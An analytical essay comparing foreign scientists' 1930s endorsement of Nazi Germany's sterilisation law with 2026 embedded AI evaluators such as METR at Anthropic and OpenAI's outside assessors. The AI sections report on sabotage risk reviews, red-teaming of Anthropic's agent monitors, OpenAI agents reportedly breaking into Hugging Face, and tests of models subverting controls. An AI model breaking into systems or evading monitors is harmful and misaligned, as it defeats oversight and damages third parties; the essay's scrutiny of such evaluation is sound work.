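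In 1938 the Völkischer Beobachter pointed to new sterilisation laws in Norway, Sweden, Finland, Estonia and Canada. An outsider can check that a law exists, but its existence does not show why legislators passed it. Kuhl suggests that the worldwide Depression may have mattered more than the German example. None of these countries used sterilisation on anything like the German scale.

Kuhl offers other explanations for the apparent decline in criticism. Germany was becoming more powerful, so its politicians could ignore foreign complaints more easily, and some foreign politicians tried to restrain such complaints. Most scientific critics had objected to possible abuse of the sterilisation law against minorities and political enemies, not to sterilisation itself, so they criticised it less as they became convinced that the courts were following the law. If Kuhl is right about this, people like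 Kopp may have helped to quieten the critics, but nobody has shown that any particular report or congress did so.

Nobody seems to have measured opinion of the German law before and after foreign experts praised it. The closest evidence is a 1937 Fortune magazine survey in which 66 per cent of respondents supported compulsory sterilisation of habitual criminals, but it covered American policy and only one point in time. Sterilisations in the United States rose from between 200 and 600 a year before 1930 to between 2,000 and 4,000 a year during the 1930s, but the Supreme Court's 1927 ruling and the Depression could both explain much of the increase.

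However, USHMM notes that leading American and British geneticists increasingly criticised the established eugenics organisations during the 1930s. In 1935 a Carnegie committee recommended that the Eugenics Record Office stop all propaganda, including campaigns for sterilisation. Carnegie forced Laughlin to retire in 1939, and the office closed on 31 December. His praise for Germany had given his critics an effective argument against him. By then, increasingly radical Nazi antisemitism was making such praise hard to defend in America.

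There is better evidence of influence on small groups of experts, which historians can trace through letters and minutes much more easily than a shift in public opinion. Between 1934 and 1936 two British learned societies ran a joint committee on race. According to Hart, some members obstructed its work, and evidence has emerged that they were taking ideological direction from German scientists. A few well-placed members could delay the committee without changing anyone else's mind. By the time mainstream British scientists publicly opposed Nazi racial views in the book *We Europeans*, they had lost the chance to make a more influential stand.

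### Foreign approval after 1945

American prosecutors tried a group of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg from 1946. Karl Brandt, who had led the killing of disabled patients, argued in his defence that the sterilisation and killing programmes drew on American ideas and experience. His evidence included Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race* and a study that mentioned Indiana's early sterilisation law. Another German doctor cited *Buck v. Bell* as a precedent for Nazi racial hygiene.

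These precedents were real, but they concerned sterilisation. No American state had authorised the murder of patients, and the judges sentenced Brandt to death. The argument would have been stronger against a charge of compulsory sterilisation, but the prosecutors tried no racial hygienist for the hundreds of thousands of operations under the 1933 law. Some prosecutors presented the killings as entirely separate from "genuine eugenics". Kuhl thinks the prosecution had some sympathy with the defendants' appeal to foreign science. It would have been awkward for Americans to prosecute Germans for compulsory sterilisation while American states still practised it.

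Scientists who escaped trial used their foreign contacts to rebuild their careers. Hans Nachtsheim, a geneticist who had not taken part in the killings, renewed his ties with American colleagues, who helped him bring geneticists with a Nazi past to the 1948 international genetics congress in Stockholm. Otmar von Verschuer asked the American geneticist Hermann Muller for a letter of recommendation and told him that real scientists needed to restore the reputation of "our science". Verschuer became professor of human genetics at Münster in 1951.

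A 1949 paper by the Berlin psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer argued for restoring the sterilisation law. He claimed that the law had not discriminated against ethnic minorities, that people abroad had received it favourably, and that an international criminal law congress, held in Berlin in 1935, had supported it. Bonhoeffer conceded that no other nation had copied the law's "rigorous compulsory character", but wrote that "in principle the problem was accepted as important everywhere". Agreeing that a problem is important is not the same as approving a compulsory law, and German officials had blurred the same difference when they publicised the Zurich resolution.

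German geneticists rejected this defence in 2008, when the German Society of Human Genetics marked the law's 75th anniversary with a statement on the scientists who had helped to write the law and carry it out. The Local's *German scientists condemn Nazi-era medical abuses* (2008) quotes the statement's conclusion that, even given the genetics of the time, it should have been clear that the planned measures were morally wrong and "biological nonsense".

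## Scientists who objected and scientists who stayed silent

Some scientists objected to Nazi race policy in the 1930s, and a few objected to the sterilisation law itself, but most said nothing in public. Waldinger (1975), in *Perspectives on Nazi Racism*, searched American books, magazines and the New York Times for scientists' responses and found that only three major American scientific organisations had officially attacked Nazi racism. Anthropologists spoke out more often than geneticists, although heredity was the geneticists' own subject. Waldinger argues that this was because most American geneticists had turned from human beings to fruit flies and cells by 1930, and did not see Nazi claims as a threat to their work.

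### Boas looks for signatures

Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist at Columbia University, campaigned against Nazi racism harder than any other American scientist. He wrote an open letter to Germany's president in March 1933, but his attempts that year and the next to organise other scientists failed. In 1935 he tried to win support for a narrower resolution against the theory that "Nordic", or northern European, people were superior to everyone else. Kuhl reports that Livingston Farrand, the president of Cornell University, and the population scientist Raymond Pearl both refused to collaborate.

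Pearl told Boas that he had "a strong aversion to round-robins by scientific men", especially on political questions. In his experience, such petitions never corrected the evil the signers complained of, and always harmed the signers and, through them, science.

Pearl knew that taking a public stand could hurt his career. In 1927 he had attacked eugenics in a popular magazine as a "mingled mess" of bad social science and prejudice, and according to *Raymond Pearl 1879-1940* he lost a job offer from Harvard over it. But lending his name to the 1935 Berlin congress was also a public act with political consequences, and he published in a German journal of racial science as late as 1937. Kuhl adds that Pearl saw some justification for antisemitic policies, so a dislike of petitions may not have been his only reason for staying silent.

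Boas next approached Earnest Hooton, a Harvard anthropologist who rejected Nordic superiority but sympathised with Madison Grant's hostility to immigrants. Hooton drafted a cautious statement. He accepted that races might differ in temperament and even intellect, and said only that nobody had yet measured such differences precisely or linked mental capacity to any physical racial trait. Most leading physical anthropologists still would not support it. C. H. Danforth, an anatomist at Stanford, replied that influential American Jews were partly responsible for "the Jewish problem" and were "overanxious to retaliate on Germany through America".

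Milder wording could not have persuaded either man, because Pearl disliked petitions in general and Danforth distrusted the people he imagined were behind this one.

Boas finally got his signatures in December 1938, a month after mobs across Germany attacked Jews and burned synagogues. The Harvard Crimson's *Resolution Urges Scientists to War On Fascist Forces* (1938) reported that 1,284 American scientists, 39 of them from Harvard, had signed a manifesto defending democracy and intellectual freedom. Boas said that the "present outrages in Germany" had made a firm stand all the more necessary, according to JTA's *Manifesto by 1284 Noted U.S. Scientists Denounces Racialism, Fascist Position on Science*.

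The signers rejected Nazi racial theories, but Waldinger points out that they were mainly protesting against political interference in science, above all the dismissal of more than 1,600 German scientists and teachers. The dismissals had begun five years earlier. He reports nothing in the manifesto about sterilisation. A few weeks later the American Anthropological Association formally condemned Nazi race doctrine, and anthropology became the first discipline to do so as a group.

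### Davenport's one-word answer

Charles Davenport, who retired in the summer of 1934 as director of the department that included the Eugenics Record Office, received a direct warning about German science that year. In May, Günther Just, a professor at Greifswald, invited him to join the editorial board of a new German journal on human heredity, and Davenport cabled back one word, "Yes."

On 26 June, Julius Bauer of the University of Vienna wrote to Davenport, urging him to recognise how strongly political decisions shaped German scientific journals. Bauer had been a candidate for second editor until the authorities forbade scientists of Jewish ancestry to edit publications in Germany. Davenport did not reply, and the journal listed him on its board until 1939, which helped it look like an ordinary international publication.

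In October 1935 Walter Landauer, a socialist geneticist who had left Germany before 1933, asked Davenport to sign a protest after the German Society for Genetics expelled Julius Schaxel for political reasons. Davenport agreed that a scientific society should not do this, but he doubted that scientists should "interfere in the public policy of another country", and he saw "no use to write protests to Mr. Hitler". He preferred to help persecuted scientists individually.

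Helping individuals was worth doing, but Davenport had been involved in public policy before. He had campaigned for American sterilisation laws and the 1924 law restricting immigration, and he was an editor of Eugenical News when it published praise for the German statute. In practice he treated criticism of the German government as politics, but saw cooperation with German scientists as part of science.

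(Waldinger, who worked from published sources, names Davenport among the geneticists most active in anti-Nazi protest. The letters that Kuhl quotes make this hard to believe.)

### Objections inside the eugenics movement

William Gregory, a palaeontologist at the American Museum of Natural History, had served the American Eugenics Society since 1923. In 1935 he threatened to cut his ties with the movement unless Eugenical News stopped publishing favourable articles about Nazi eugenics. Pearl urged him to reconsider, for reasons that Kuhl finds unclear. The journal nevertheless printed Clarence Campbell's praise of German racial policy the following spring.

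Objectors at international meetings were just as isolated. When a French participant at the 1935 Berlin congress attacked the scientific basis of sterilisation laws, Ernst Rüdin and several foreign eugenicists answered him angrily. At Scheveningen the next year, the Dutch geneticist G. P. Frets was the only delegate to criticise compulsion.

A larger group, whom historians call reform eugenicists, wanted to choose which individuals should have children rather than rank whole races. They disliked Nazi antisemitism but admired the sterilisation programme. Roswell Johnson, another editor of Eugenical News, regretted that the progress of eugenics under Hitler had "suffered by being linked with anti-Semitism". He feared that Germany would fall behind by persecuting Jews of superior heredity.

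In 1937 Frederick Osborn, a leader of the American Eugenics Society, called the Nazi eugenics programme the "most important experiment which has ever been tried". He doubted that compulsory sterilisation achieved more than voluntary, but in May 1938 he complained that the public opposed an "excellent" programme because of its Nazi origin. When Boas invited him onto a new committee on race research, Osborn accepted but asked the committee not to emphasise German race policy.

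### Critics of sterilisation itself

The Catholic Church rejected the policy. The pope denied in his 1930 encyclical that a government had any direct power over the bodies of people who had committed no crime, so a correct diagnosis and a fair hearing could not make the operation acceptable. A favourable report from a visitor to the courts therefore did not answer the Church's objection. *Eugenic sterilization and a qualified Nazi analogy* (Sofair and Kaldjian, 2000) lists Catholic opposition, public unease, federal democracy, judicial review and scrutiny by doctors among the reasons American support for eugenic sterilisation gradually weakened.

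Amberson, writing in the left-wing press, questioned whether doctors could identify the conditions named in the German law. Testers usually set the upper limit of feeblemindedness at a mental age of twelve, and so many people scored near that line that a slightly different test would move large numbers across it. He cited a report that doctors had diagnosed epilepsy in people who were infested with tapeworm larvae. He also quoted the biologist Lancelot Hogben on rickets, which runs in families because families share poverty and bad diets. Amberson asked how anyone could expect the "avowed exterminators of Marxians, pacifists, and Jews" to judge impartially who should have children.

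A Communist magazine had its own reasons for attacking Hitler, and few American doctors would have read it. But Amberson took most of his scientific points from published work that a doctor could have looked up, including a 1925 book by Abraham Myerson, a Boston neurologist.

Myerson later led the most thorough professional review of the subject. According to The New Atlantis (2007), the American Neurological Association set up a committee in 1934 to investigate sterilisation in institutions for the mentally ill. Its members examined the evidence on heredity, which Holmes and the Eugenical News reviewer had taken for granted. Time's *Medicine* quotes their finding that most of the legislation rested "more upon a desire to elevate the human race than upon proven facts". They added that neither psychiatry nor human genetics was close to being an exact science.

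The committee published its evidence as a book in 1936. *Eugenical Sterilization*, a review of the book, reports that the rate of each mental disease at a given age had changed little in twenty years, which did not support the fear of a growing hereditary burden. People with serious mental illness also seemed to marry and have children at low rates. Even Popenoe had conceded that no large group of patients in California's asylums would have enough children to replace itself, with or without sterilisation. If he was right, sterilising those patients could change the next generation very little.

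The committee still accepted voluntary operations in selected cases, and some eugenicists welcomed its work. *Summary of the round table conference held at the New York Academy* records Ellsworth Huntington, another reform eugenicist, saying in 1937 that work like Myerson's "clears the air". The review did not stop eugenic sterilisation in the United States, which, according to The New Atlantis, did not significantly decline until after the Second World War.

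### Approval in the medical journals

Doctors outside the eugenics societies could read praise for Germany in their own journals. Sofair and Kaldjian reviewed editorials from 1930 to 1945 in the New England Journal of Medicine and the Journal of the American Medical Association, and doubted that the American medical profession's alliance with eugenics had been short-lived. Morgan's *Yale Study*, a Reuters report on their research, quotes a 1934 editorial in the New England journal calling Germany "perhaps the most progressive nation in restricting fecundity among the unfit".

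The journal had printed eugenic views before. *Ridding the Race of His Defective Blood* (Lombardo, 2024) describes a speech it published in 1923, under an earlier name, in which the surgeon William Mayo encouraged eugenic fears about the poor and criminals. Editorials are better evidence of editors' beliefs than of most doctors' beliefs. Still, general medical editors praised German policy even though, unlike Laughlin and Popenoe, they had no obvious career interest in the German law.

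The New England Journal of Medicine published almost nothing about the persecution of Jews. The historians Joelle Abi-Rached and Allan Brandt searched its back issues and found a brief notice about Jewish doctors in 1933, an article on German health insurance in 1935, and then nothing until 1944 (*How do you read organization's silence over rise of Nazism?*, Harvard Gazette, 2024). The American Medical Association's journal and *Science* had both reported the persecution, so ignorance doesn't convincingly explain the silence.

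Michael Davis, an American health reformer, and Gertrud Kroeger, a German nurse, wrote the 1935 article. Why Evolution Is True's *The New England Journal of Medicine apologizes for not recognizing the attack* (2024) reproduces the exchange that followed. Joseph Muller, a dermatologist, complained that the article omitted more than 3,000 doctors who had lost their livelihoods. Davis replied that this "deplorable repressive policy" had "no bearing on the main point", which was that the organised medical profession now had more responsibility for insured patients. But he had told readers that German doctors had gained power without saying which doctors the profession had driven out. Eugenical News had similarly narrowed its question when it set aside opinions of the Nazi government.

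### What most scientific critics left alone

Boas's resolution and the anthropologists' statements were about race. Kuhl argues that the leading scientific critics concentrated on antisemitism, Nordic superiority and the ban on mixed marriages, and that several of them were eugenicists themselves. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist and a socialist, wrote that there was "not one iota of evidence from genetics" for German claims about racial inequality. But he wanted to improve the human race by encouraging "capable" people to have children and preventing "inferior" people from doing so.

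In 1936 thirty American geneticists asked the organisers of an international congress in Moscow for a session on whether theories of racial superiority had any scientific basis and whether eugenic measures could definitely improve society. Davenport refused to support the session because he expected an "angry, political debate". The German government planned a boycott in response to the request, but the Soviet authorities then cancelled the congress.

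At a 1939 meeting in Edinburgh, a group of geneticists issued a manifesto. They condemned racism but hoped to raise the average person's inherited abilities nearly to the level of the most gifted. Kuhl treats the manifesto as a resolution against Nazi race policy, while Waldinger calls it innocuous because it did not address the political conflict of the time. Neither describes it as an attack on the sterilisation law.

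Robert Cook, the editor of the Journal of Heredity, signed the Moscow request. He almost certainly also wrote a passage in the journal, quoted by Hektoen International, that credits the German authorities with "a sincere attempt" to apply the law "in a just and enlightened manner". The author admitted that nobody could prove this and relied on "a certain amount of indirect evidence". Cook could oppose theories of racial superiority and vouch for the sterilisation law without contradicting himself, because he judged the law by whether officials were using it as a racial weapon.

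A critic who used Cook's test had less to object to because the courts kept to the listed diagnoses. Even the arbitrary rulings that Eliot Slater reported in 1936 did not count as racial misuse under that test. American scientists also had a reason to avoid the subject. Waldinger points out that most American states had compulsory sterilisation laws of their own, so Americans who condemned Germany's could be accused of hypocrisy.

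### The Carnegie Institution reviews its own experts

The Carnegie Institution of Washington had more power over American eugenicists than any petitioner, because it paid for the Eugenics Record Office. *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office* explains that a wealthy widow, Mrs E. H. Harriman, founded the office and later gave it to the institution with an endowment of $500,000. In 1935, after Davenport had retired, an advisory committee examined the office's work.

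One member was L. C. Dunn, the Columbia geneticist to whom Popenoe had privately defended the German law. Dunn gave his opinion to Carnegie's president that July in *L.C. Dunn letter to President Merriam, about eugenics in the U. S.* He thought only the office's archives of family histories were unique. He called them pioneering work, but wrote that researchers could now measure, describe and diagnose people much more accurately. Unless Carnegie was committed to running its own programme on human heredity, he thought scientists in universities and other laboratories could probably achieve much the same results. Laughlin had used the office's records to argue for his model sterilisation law, so doubts about their accuracy also applied to his case for it.

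The committee recommended against propaganda campaigns on birth control, racial consciousness and immigration as well as sterilisation, and told the office to cut its close ties with Eugenical News. Laughlin received at least one reviewer's opinion early, since the archive record of Dunn's letter shows that a copy reached him on 1 August 1935.

Kuhl writes that the office did become more restrained. But it was advertising a Nazi propaganda film to high schools two years after the committee had told it to give up propaganda, so Carnegie cannot have enforced the recommendation strictly. Carnegie had access to the office's records, outside scientists to assess them and control of the money, yet it took more than four years to force Laughlin out and close the office.

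## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

The Carnegie Institution could inspect the Eugenics Record Office's files and cut off its funding. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened many of its files to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR has no control over Anthropic's funding or decisions, but if its evaluators find something wrong, they can tell Anthropic and, within limits, the public.

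### Amodei's pledge

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI developers to improve their models more slowly. To let outsiders check whether developers keep a promise to slow down, he proposed that each leading developer take in embedded evaluators, who would have continuing access much like an employee's. He gave METR as an example.

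These evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and said Anthropic was committing to this unilaterally. Four days later, Gyges (2026) quoted this passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* to attack it.

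Amodei also set out some terms, which Krywko summarised for Scientific American in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

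### The terms of access

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team this access. By then it had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and it was using the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators would see the private information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

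Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company had no veto over what METR published. EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both accounts were right, and within three weeks METR published a report that showed how much the power to require redactions mattered.

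METR takes no money from Anthropic. It relies mainly on donations and says it cannot accept any from employees of the leading AI developers. But Anthropic and several of its competitors give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models.

Gyges argues that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Amodei made his promise in public, so breaking it would be embarrassing, but that protects METR much less than a law or an enforceable contract would.

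### A year of reviews

METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR criticises the argument but does not build a complete case of its own, so each review depends heavily on what Anthropic chose to write about.

The first review, in October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts against the people who use or oversee it. According to METR (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment and thought the redactions were justified on balance.

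A second sabotage review, on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March 2026. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) examined each of the report's five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR concluded that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about one.

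METR also did work that did not depend on Anthropic's written arguments. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, a METR staff member spent three weeks that spring attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's most critical review came in May. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) replied that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility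 that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have learned that METR thought Anthropic had not proved its case. METR also published a second version of the review to cover corrections it expected from Anthropic, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

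In its October announcement, Anthropic said it had worked with METR on "several reviews" of its risk reports over the past year. It linked to the reviews but did not summarise them. Readers who followed the link could find the objections, but most probably learned only that the reviews existed.

### What METR published from the inside

METR published the main findings of its work inside Anthropic on 5 November. It had asked how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's AI research. This matters for safety because models that help build better models could improve faster than people can study or control them.

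The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. This work, which would have taken one person roughly half a year, began a month before Amodei's pledge and two months before Anthropic's announcement, so it is unclear how much of it depended on the new arrangement.

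METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, which could explain the difference. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

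Readers could not see much of the evidence behind these judgements. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

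That reason fits Amodei's exception for proprietary information, but a right to redact anything non-public is wider than the three categories he listed in September. The redactions were also much heavier than in METR's previous work with the company. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic and three other developers, METR could write that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. By November METR had access to far more information but could publish a smaller share of what mattered to its conclusions.

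METR had negotiated one useful protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's readers at least knew how long the evaluators had worked, what kinds of material they had seen and where the gaps were, whereas Marie Kopp had told American eugenicists only that she had read German case histories "in large number".

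In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that its private case was stronger than the one it could publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He also wanted Congress to see the full version, which a subpoena could make possible without giving the evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

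### Did METR contradict Anthropic?

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

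Small differences around two mattered because the early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy appears to be at about that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought it looked as though the company had crossed the threshold by November.

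A developer that controlled its evaluator would hardly have wanted this published, so the review is good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic on a point that matters. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish something seriously damaging to Anthropic. Amodei had made AI's growing role in building new AI the first concern of his September essay, and a finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before supported his argument and might even appeal to investors.

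However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR lists among its technical staff, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Evaluators who change their minds after seeing the evidence are more believable than those who, like most of the American visitors to Germany, find what they already believed.

### Gyges's case against METR

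Gyges answered the essay's title question with "No," arguing that METR lacked independence, staff and authority, and that its lack of independence was the most serious problem.

METR had already disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some AI company staff. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought it had understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw by this standard. METR did not say in the statement how many of its staff had such ties or whether any of them worked on Anthropic. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

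Two academics worried that embedding would create new ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks start to see employees as friends and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Evaluators who talk to staff for months will probably get to know some of them.

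Gyges's financial argument is more mixed. The free tokens are worth millions of dollars, so refusing cash does not make METR fully independent. Gyges also links METR to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges concedes that METR has mostly cut this tie but suspects, while admitting to having no proof, that ten million dollars reached it from Coefficient on a tacit understanding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

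METR's other donors make this chain less worrying. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and its supporters include large American foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. It could probably use that money to buy many of the tokens it now gets free, but only developers can give it inside access to their unreleased models. If METR became unwelcome at Anthropic, it would lose its access there but keep most of its income.

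METR also has some stake in the success of the kind of policy it evaluates. It helped to develop the idea that developers should tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, and in 2023 it published an explanation of why it found such "responsible scaling policies" promising. Anthropic has a policy of this kind, and METR now judges whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in it. Harry Laughlin had a similar stake when the journal he co-edited compared the German law to his own model law. Unlike the journal's anonymous reviewer, METR describes its part openly, and in November it used the threshold to question Anthropic's account of itself.

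Gyges cited METR's statement that it had about 35 employees and guessed that only a tiny fraction of them worked directly on evaluating models. METR's website listed 25 technical staff in late November, so the fraction may be larger than Gyges thought, but Anthropic employs thousands. Two and a half people could investigate one well-defined question in eleven weeks, but six could hardly monitor every safety practice, incident and training process at a company that size, and Amodei had described something closer to that broader task. Chiodo goes further, arguing that an audit team needs someone with matching expertise for every role on the development team.

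Gyges's argument about authority is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors work for a government, and a bank cannot opt out of supervision. METR can publish, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run, and its evaluators know that Anthropic could ask them to leave.

Neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have replied to Gyges directly, though their published policies address some of the criticisms. METR says it discloses conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial part of that standard through the donations it receives. The operational part is more doubtful, because METR could not do this kind of work without access that Anthropic controls.

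### What METR has vouched for

METR has publicly agreed with a few specific conclusions. It accepted that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research, and that the risk from the models of 15 July was low. It has also judged particular redactions reasonable. These statements do not cover later models, and METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 separately in September.

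METR has not said that it checked Anthropic as a whole and found it safe, but people who hear that independent evaluators work inside the company may well conclude this. After some early work on GPT-4 and Claude, METR had to explain that it had not audited either model and that the tests had been informal pilots. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors makes this misunderstanding more likely, because the public expects a supervisor to step in when a bank is in danger.

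METR also has yet to report on much of the job Amodei described. Its November review covered one of Anthropic's commitments, the early warning threshold, but METR does not seem to have published a general check on whether the company follows its safety practices. On 5 December, METR's front page still featured the November assessment as its main work on Anthropic. Amodei had wanted embedded evaluators so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. The first major result was that Anthropic had been speeding up, although most of the period METR measured came before his pledge.

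## OpenAI's outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Dario Amodei made a very similar promise the same day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was under particular pressure at the time because in July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November it signed agreements with four outside groups, which it calls assessors, but it gave them much less access than an employee has.

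### From pledge to agreement

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations since the launch of GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods. But outsiders often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, adds that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it.

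On 22 September OpenAI said it would let outsiders assess models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). A longer document that day gave more detail. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. They would check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training methods rewarded deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

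OpenAI also signed the White House accord on superintelligence, as did Anthropic. The signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that promise did not require giving anyone an employee's access. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

### What the four assessors may examine

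OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is dated 16 November. The four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, have very different tasks.

Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert the controls on them, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring records and researchers who could explain them. Apollo plans two public reports.

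METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a training run in which the model learns from rewards. The first phase of the assessment covers only that run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR may examine samples of the model's saved versions, its recorded attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. In October, outsiders with deep access published gaps they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since reported changes and provisionally agreed to another test of that monitoring.

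Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and read the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

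Goodfire studies the computations inside AI models, and it will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's reported recent interest in buying it makes OpenAI an unusual client. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should probably not count Goodfire as a fourth outside check.

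Apollo's pilot would involve about 24 person-months of work, roughly four times what METR spent on its study of AI research at Anthropic. Staffing is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on what Apollo can find out.

### What they may publish

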